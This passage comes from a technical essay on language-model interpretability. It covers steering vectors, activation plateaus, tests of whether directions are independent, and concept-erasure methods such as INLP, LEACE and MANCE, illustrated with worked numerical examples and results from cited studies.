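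An overlap this small could easily arise by chance. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.022 with d, so about one in 18 would reach 0.035. If the component along d were all that mattered, about one random vector in 18 of length 20 should make the model write code, which would be easy to test. The original vector has length 7, so it would need a cosine of only 0.1 with d to have the same component. That is surprisingly low for a method that looks for the most effective vector of that length.

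The failed averages are stronger evidence against this explanation. An average of several vectors is usually shorter than the vectors themselves, but its component along d is the average of theirs. If 20 vectors each have a component of 0.7 along d, so does their average, and under this explanation it should have produced code. The total length of the added vector must therefore matter as well as its component along d.

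The remaining explanation is that layers 9 to 16 map many different inputs to nearly the same state. Each new vector was optimized only to reproduce the old result at layer 16, which amounts to a direct search for such inputs. Non-linear layers can also explain why length matters, because a short vector may not push neurons past their thresholds.

But the 800 vectors probably have related effects. One commenter suggested that each might promote a different token that is common in code. In the rescaled average of 20 vectors, each contributes only 1/√20, or 22%, of its original length. Single vectors failed at 35% of their original length, yet the average worked, so the contributions must reinforce one another somewhere in the later layers. The observations best fit a combination of the two explanations, in which the vectors push some later computation the same way, and this takes effect only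 if the total change is large enough.

The experiment does not show that the model uses 800 directions to represent code. Gradient descent found these vectors, and they are long enough that adding them may push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. One could test whether the model uses these directions by having it write code without steering and checking whether its activations have large components along any of them.

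### Perpendicular changes to a steering vector

If later layers map different inputs to the same state, one can change a steering vector without changing its effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument formally. Adding a small vector v changes the model's next-token scores by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect, whatever the angle between them. One could not tell from the model's behaviour which of the two is the "real" direction for a concept.

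Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They added a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to the steering vector, and used classifiers to score the resulting text for the trait. The scores changed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems because a vector of length 1 may be small compared with the activation and the steering vector.

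In a second test, the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector and changed the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering did. Later layers clearly respond to such a vector, even if the trait stays about the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how many directions have no effect on J's output, but they used the covariance of activations on 200 prompts. The rank of that matrix cannot exceed 199, whatever the later layers do, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the covariance and J.

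Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that the perpendicular part of a steering vector can determine whether steering works. For each input, they consider an axis from the current activation to one that would express the target concept fluently. Researchers compute a steering vector from many inputs, so it usually deviates from the axis for any one of them. This perpendicular deviation can bring out the concept or delay it, depending on its direction.

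Two steering vectors with the same cosine to the axis can therefore have different effects. The favourable directions depend on which other concepts are involved, so they differ between inputs. Gao and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that one cannot infer these directions from the difference between the two activations. Their theory explains why steering succeeds on some inputs and fails on others, but it can't predict the result for a given input.

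### Activation plateaus

As a transformer's activation is moved further from its original value, the output often barely changes at first and then changes abruptly. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, call the initial range, where the output barely changes, an activation plateau. In an early layer of the smallest GPT-2, they rotated the last token's activation in random directions while keeping its length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. At that angle, the component along the original direction had shrunk to 77% of the activation's length, and the new perpendicular component had grown to 64% of it.

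Near-orthogonality alone cannot explain why the output does not change immediately when a real activation is moved in a random direction. Heimersheim and Mendel also made random changes to artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and the output began to change immediately. One commenter suggested that near-orthogonality is enough, since a random change hardly affects any particular read-out, but also offered a better explanation: training rewards a model for responding consistently to similar inputs, while nothing in training controls how it responds to activations that never occur.

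In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the mechanism behind activation plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and moved the activation gradually from one to the other. For some pairs of texts, the output stayed close to the first text's output (the plateau), then switched quickly to the second's. Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the switch sharper.

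When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the MLP outputs constant, the plateaus disappeared, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalisation, so they do not depend on rescaling. MLPs evidently make different activations on the same side of a boundary more alike, and this kind of many-to-one mapping could explain the code vectors. Those vectors also behaved as if they had to cross a boundary, having no visible effect at length 7 but completely changing the output at length 20.

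### Do some directions matter sooner?

Theories of computation in superposition predict that the length of a plateau depends on the direction. A network that computes with overlapping features over many layers has to suppress the interference between them before it builds up. Its output should therefore barely change when a small change is spread over many features, but should respond when a change of the same size is concentrated in a few. Heimersheim and Mendel used directions towards other real activations as a stand-in for changes in a few features, and found that the output changed sooner along these than along directions towards artificial activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports the same pattern.

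Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from an activation x towards a target t is t − x, so moving along it also removes part of x. This alone has a large effect. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, real and artificial activations gave almost the same results. Heimersheim has since said that he is less confident in the original finding. (The flaw matters less when the length stays fixed, because the path then depends only on the part of t perpendicular to x. Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight additions.)

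Later evidence supports a smaller effect. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) measured how fast the output starts to change when a very small vector is added to the activations. From layer 3 onwards, adding differences between real activations had more effect than adding random directions, including random directions with the same covariance as the activations.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran the most careful test, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They built directions for concepts such as gender, wealth and various languages by subtracting average activations, then took pairs with a cosine below 0.1 and made them exactly perpendicular. They rotated an activation towards one direction, the other, or a mixture of the two, and measured the angle needed to change the activation near the end of the model by a set amount.

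They summarise the results with an exponent p, assuming the response depends on |v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ, where v₁ and v₂ are the components of the change along the two directions, each scaled by the model's sensitivity to it. If p is 2, only the total length matters, so an equal mixture has the same effect as a change of the same length along one direction. If p is larger, the mixture has to be longer by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) to have the same effect. In the limit of very large p, each component has its own threshold and the mixture has to be 41% longer.

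| Type of direction | Median exponent |
|---|---|
| Concept directions | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 2.19 |
| MELBO vectors | 2.16 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 1.97 |

These figures are for Gemma-2-9B, but concept directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models. The controls include differences between unrelated activations, so the flaw in the 2024 comparison cannot explain the result. The effect is small, though. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% longer than a change along a single direction. The true effect may be larger, because the estimated directions are probably inaccurate. In a small network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to them was about 0.8.

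A high exponent for one pair of directions does not prove that they have separate thresholds. If later layers map two perpendicular directions to partly opposite ones, a mixture of the two has less effect even in a purely linear network. This could explain the average result only if it happened systematically for concept directions and not for the controls. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that the model may move unusual activations back towards the range it normally uses, without treating individual features specially. In preliminary work, they found that some directions with high exponents do not behave like features in other ways.

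### Can a prompt produce a steered activation?

Experiments that add vectors may put a model into states it never reaches on its own. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A random shift of one of these points has probability zero of landing exactly on another.

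Researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations rather than choosing them at random. Mishra and colleagues therefore prove a second version for vectors computed by subtracting the average activation of one group of prompts from that of another, where each group has at least two prompts. A third version covers a vector chosen to make a steered activation match the activation from another prompt. Even then, the activations at the next token almost surely differ.

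The theorems assume that the activation functions in the MLPs are smooth in a strong sense, which holds for tanh and GELU but not for ReLU. They also assume that training started from random weights and took a finite number of steps. "Almost surely" refers to the random choice of those weights, so exceptional models could exist. The proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision, which makes exact matches possible. Mishra and colleagues leave the effect of coarser number formats to future work.

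The result concerns only exact matches, so it doesn't show that a steered activation is far from all natural ones. It would also hold for a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, which would have no noticeable effect on the model. It doesn't depend on angles either, because even steering exactly along a feature's representation vector almost surely produces an activation that matches no natural one.

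Mishra and colleagues provide some evidence about distance. In three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, they tried to reconstruct prompts from activations by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This recovered the original prompts from natural activations. When the activations were steered, no token came close to a match, and the nearest ones usually spelled out the original prompt. But the search considered only prompts of the same length and fixed one token at a time, so it does not rule out a close match from a very different prompt.

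The theorems also don't rule out a prompt that produces the same behaviour, although the paper sometimes states its conclusion as if they did. Different activations can lead to the same output, as they do on a plateau. For example, Turner and colleagues' wedding vector improved predictions on wedding-related sentences about as much as including the word "weddings" in the prompt did, although the activations almost certainly differed.

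### Testing independence by intervention

Testing whether two directions are independent requires changing one and tracking the other through the later layers. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that orthogonality did not guarantee independence under intervention. They propose a stricter condition, representational independence, which holds when removing either direction from the activations leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered.

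In the example with one neuron, the two axes fail this test. If the activation is (1, 1), removing the second coordinate before the layer changes the first coordinate after it from 2 to 1. But the test covers only the inputs one tries. Inputs with just one of the two features would never activate the neuron, so they wouldn't reveal the interaction.

Taken literally, the condition is also too strict. Removing a component shortens the activation, which raises its cosine with any other direction it contains, even if no later layer responds to the removal. If the removed component was a tenth as long as the activation, the other cosines rise by about 0.5%. A practical test therefore needs to allow a tolerance or compare read-outs instead of cosines.

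Interventions can also make two directions seem connected when the model never connects them. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary model with one coordinate g that records whether the subject of a sentence is male (−1) or female (+1). No later layer uses g. Another direction n, perpendicular to g, controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Now suppose we copy the component along the direction halfway between them, (g + n)/√2, from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man. Both subjects are singular, so the two components differ only because of gender, by 2/√2 = √2. Copying therefore adds √2 × (g + n)/√2 = g + n to the activation, which moves it one unit along n. If that is enough to change the verb from "is" to "are", the experiment seems to show that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural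 verbs.

Sutter and colleagues found that a standard method for locating features by intervention learns such combinations in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They say it is hard to define when two directions in a deep network operate independently, so they offer conditions that should usually be sufficient instead of a full definition. In their imaginary model, g and n are independent because no later layer uses g, and they would still be independent if the angle between them were 60°.

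## What does removing a direction leave intact?

Removing one direction from an activation usually leaves unrelated features almost unchanged, but it often fails to completely remove the concept associated with that direction. A non-linear probe can often still detect the concept afterwards, and the model's later layers may still be able to use it because they are non-linear too.

### How removal changes other read-outs

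Projection removal turns an activation x into x − ⟨u, x⟩u, where u has length 1. The read-out along a probe b_j becomes

⟨b_j, x⟩ − ⟨b_j, u⟩⟨u, x⟩.

Removing a direction u from an activation x changes a read-out by an amount that depends on ⟨u, x⟩, which measures how much of u the activation contains. An activation perpendicular to u is therefore unchanged. Adding a steering vector instead changes the read-out by the same amount on every input.

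The activation in the steering example has length 100 in 4,096 dimensions. If u is a random direction, the activation's component along u, ⟨u, x⟩, is typically about 1.56, and removing it changes a random probe's reading by about 1.56/64, or 0.02. If the component is 30, removing it changes a random probe's reading by about 0.5, and the reading of a probe with a cosine of 0.3 with u by 9.

Removal also takes away part of each feature's own signal. In the notation of Garg and colleagues, where a_j is the representation vector of feature j, the loss per unit of the feature's strength is ⟨b_j, u⟩⟨u, a_j⟩. This product is tiny when both overlaps are small. For vectors of length 1, it is 1/4,096, or about 0.02%, when both cosines are 1/64, and 9% when both are 0.3. Removing k random directions from a d-dimensional space removes about k/d of a feature's signal on average.

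If feature directions are nearly orthogonal, removing a few of them should do little direct damage to unrelated features, as long as the activation has no large component along the removed directions.

### Removing relative to the mean

Setting a component to zero can change activations drastically, because zero may be far from any value the component normally takes. Suppose activations have an average component of 30 along u, with a standard deviation of 5. Zero is then six standard deviations below the average, so removing the component shifts every activation by about 30, even for inputs unrelated to the concept. Such a direction would not be unusual, since most models' activations share a large mean.

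One can instead set the component to its average. If μ is the mean activation, the result is

x − ⟨u, x − μ⟩u.

This moves a typical input by only 5. The mean squared change is 25, compared with 30² + 5² = 925 for setting the component to zero.

Both versions remove the same information, since their results differ only by the constant vector 30u. But setting the component to zero also steers every input by −30u. The output of a probe with a cosine of 0.3 with u then falls by 9 on every input, and the biases in later layers no longer match, because training fitted them to a component of about 30. For this reason, researchers often remove a component relative to a reference point. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that using the mean as the reference point minimizes the mean squared change.

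### Which direction to remove

A classifier trained to detect the concept seems an obvious source for the direction, but removing its direction can leave much of the concept behind. The earlier example of true and false statements about arithmetic shows why. Let z be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let n be an unrelated property that averages zero. The activation is

x = (z, z + n).

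The best probe is (1, 0), which reads z without any of n. Removing that direction leaves (0, z + n), which still contains z. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a new classifier can still tell true from false with 69% accuracy.

The difference between the average true and the average false activation points along (1, 1) instead. Removing this direction leaves (−n/2, n/2), which no longer contains z. The removal also shortens the part that represents n to 71% of its original length, because n's direction, (0, 1), is not perpendicular to (1, 1).

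*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the removal to catch what the first pass leaves behind. It trains a linear classifier, removes the classifier's direction, trains a new classifier on the result, and continues until no classifier does better than guessing the most common class. In the truth example, the second classifier would use (0, 1), and removing that direction as well leaves (0, 0), which erases both the truth value and n.

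Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the embeddings of the 7,500 words most strongly associated with men and the 7,500 most strongly associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the "gender subspace".

Removing a single well-chosen direction can work as well as removing many, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the experiments with Mean Projection, which removes the difference between the class means. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did with 10 to 15. They explain that the classifier INLP used, a support vector machine, chooses its direction mainly from the points near the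 boundary between the classes. The mean uses every point, although a few extreme points can distort it.

Mean Projection also disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less than INLP did. INLP did better on some other tests, including correlation with human judgements of word similarity (0.49, against 0.37 for Mean Projection). But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to Mean Projection, so the improvement had nothing to do with gender.

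### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores its input if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. To prove the "if" part, note that a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. If the loss is convex, as the usual losses for training classifiers are, the average loss on a class is at least the loss at that average score. When all classes share one mean, the average score is the same for every class, so always giving that score would do at least as well.

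Many linear edits make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared change. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here W whitens the activations, P projects them onto the directions that are correlated with the class labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. When there are only two classes and the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

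r(x) = x − ⟨b, x − μ⟩a, with b = Σ⁻¹a / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a),

where a is the difference between the class means. LEACE thus reads the concept with a probe vector b and subtracts it along a representation vector a. Ordinary projection removal uses one vector for both.

In the truth example, a is (2, 2) and b is (1/2, 0). LEACE subtracts z from both coordinates and leaves (0, n), which removes the truth value without changing n. More generally, it changes the read-out of another feature's probe b_j by −⟨b, x − μ⟩⟨b_j, a⟩. The damage to other features therefore depends on the angle between their probes and the concept's representation vector.

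Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make an activation longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied it throughout a network, the activations in some models grew until the computation failed. They solved this by mixing in some orthogonal projection wherever the total variance would otherwise have increased. LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the edit, since the class means of new data will differ slightly.

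### Side effects in language models

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove linear information about gender from BERT's final-layer representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, while the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

How much information remains intact depends heavily on how many directions are removed. For part of speech, with 18 categories such as noun and verb, LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and linear classifiers could still predict part of speech better than chance afterward. If those directions were random, an unrelated feature would lose about 2% of its signal to LEACE and 47% to INLP. The two methods could also lead to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech, because removal affected predictions most at layer 11 with LEACE but at layer 6 with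 INLP.

Belrose and colleagues then removed part of speech from the input to every layer of several larger models. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also tested SAL, an earlier method that makes the class means equal using an orthogonal projection relative to zero. The table shows how many bits the models needed to encode each byte of text, where lower is better.

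| Removed | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Part of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| Part of speech, with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 |
| All context (token frequencies only) | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost no harm, as near-orthogonality predicts. LEACE and SAL both remove all linear information about part of speech, so the large gap between their results must come from how much else they damage. SAL ignores both the mean and the correlations between directions, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

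After LEACE removed part-of-speech information, Pythia 6.9B predicted text worse than a model that ignores context, which suggests that the removal damaged more than Pythia's use of part of speech. Belrose and colleagues take the effect of LEACE as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech, but their control only removes the same number of random directions, and these usually account for much less of an activation than directions that separate nouns from verbs.

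### Non-linear traces

Classes with equal means can still differ in other ways. Suppose that, after removal, a coordinate x is always 0 for one class and either 2 or −2, equally often, for the other. Both classes average 0, so no linear probe can use this coordinate. But the outputs of two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) add up to 0 for the first class and 2 for the second. An MLP layer can therefore turn the difference in spread back into a difference in means, which any later layer can read linearly.

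Real representations often contain such traces. After INLP reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy on the gendered word embeddings, a small neural network still identified the gender of 85.0% of the words. After Mean Projection, the figure was 81.6%.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts from activations halfway through each model: a person's gender in a biography, sycophancy, and whether a response is safe. They then trained new non-linear probes to detect each concept. The table gives the average accuracy of these probes and, in brackets, the change in accuracy on a task that erasure should leave intact (for gender, predicting profession).

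| Concept | Most common class | After LEACE | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% (+0.2) | 53.9% (−1.4) |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% (0.0) | 56.0% (−0.4) |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% (+0.8) | 51.2% (0.0) |

LEACE barely affected the other tasks but left much of each concept in place. For gender, the results ranged from complete removal in Gemma-3-12B to a probe accuracy of 88.9% in Llama-3.2-3B. Small changes on the other tasks are therefore not evidence that LEACE removed the concept.

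MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences in covariance between the classes. After that, it repeatedly trains a non-linear probe and moves each activation to lower the probe's score, but only in directions in which similar natural activations vary. Without this restriction, the edits did more damage and removed less of the concept.

The near-perfect results for MANCE++ are probably somewhat optimistic, because Avitan and colleagues chose the best of up to 60 rounds using the same test data they report results on. They also acknowledge that a probe's failure does not guarantee that the information is gone. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which an attribute seemed protected, but new classifiers of the same architecture could often still recover it.

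Other studies found that more complete erasure can remove more of the information meant to be kept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that the best earlier methods left gender or race detectable in BERT at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to minimise a measure of statistical dependence that also covers non-linear relationships. It brought gender detection close to chance but reduced profession accuracy by an amount that varied with the model. The loss was mild for representations from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when profession labels were available during erasure. Avitan and colleagues tested Obliviator on 13 models, allowing profession accuracy to fall by at most 5 points, and it did not bring gender detection down to chance in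 any of them.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a projection with an adjustable number of dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions made the concept harder to recover but discarded more of the space. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that linear methods are provable but incomplete, while non-linear methods work better but have few guarantees. It proposes an autoencoder with guarantees that hold under stated conditions. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every non-linear probe without damaging the activations, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

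Removing one direction completely could still leave other directions that have the same effect on later layers. For example, hundreds of orthogonal vectors each made a model write code.

### Concepts that go together

A concept can also remain detectable because other features predict it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that uses the verb "go" only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. If one removes the direction for grammatical number, the choice of verb still reveals whether it is singular or plural. Hiding this completely would also require removing the difference between "go" and "walk". Therefore, if a concept can still be decoded after a direction is removed, that does not prove the direction was the wrong one.

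To exclude such correlations, Guerner and colleagues took the component along the removed direction from one text's activation and combined it with the rest of the activation from another text. They measured how much information about the concept remained in the rest of the activation, using the model's own next-word probabilities instead of a trained probe. For singular and plural verbs, LEACE removed 78% of the information in GPT-2 Large and 76% in Llama 2, with almost no loss of other information about the next word. For grammatical gender in a small French GPT-2, it removed only 57%. Across all the concepts, which also included opinions in restaurant reviews, an average of 64% of the information about the concept was removed and 83% of the other information was kept.

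Correlation between a task and an attribute, such as profession and gender, also limits what any linear method can achieve. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the attribute's classes have equal means overall and the task is still linearly readable, then the attribute must be linearly readable within at least one of the task's classes.

For example, take equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, where 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons are women. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, whatever their gender. The average is then 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so the score predicts gender. Linear erasure has to make these two averages equal. To keep nurses scoring 1 point more than surgeons of the same gender, it must make women score 0.6 less than men in the same profession, so the score now predicts gender among nurses.

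Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a classifier that predicts professions from BERT representations of biographies. Within each profession, they measured how much more often the classifier was right about one gender than the other. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations. Making the average representation the same for men and women over all the biographies did not ensure equal accuracy for men and women in the same profession.

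He and colleagues confirmed the effect in image models. In chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE removed information about the tube from the representations, classifiers could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. They propose removing only the difference in means between patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis. This restored most of the accuracy lost to LEACE in diagnosing a collapsed lung, but one can still use the diagnosis to guess which patients have a tube.
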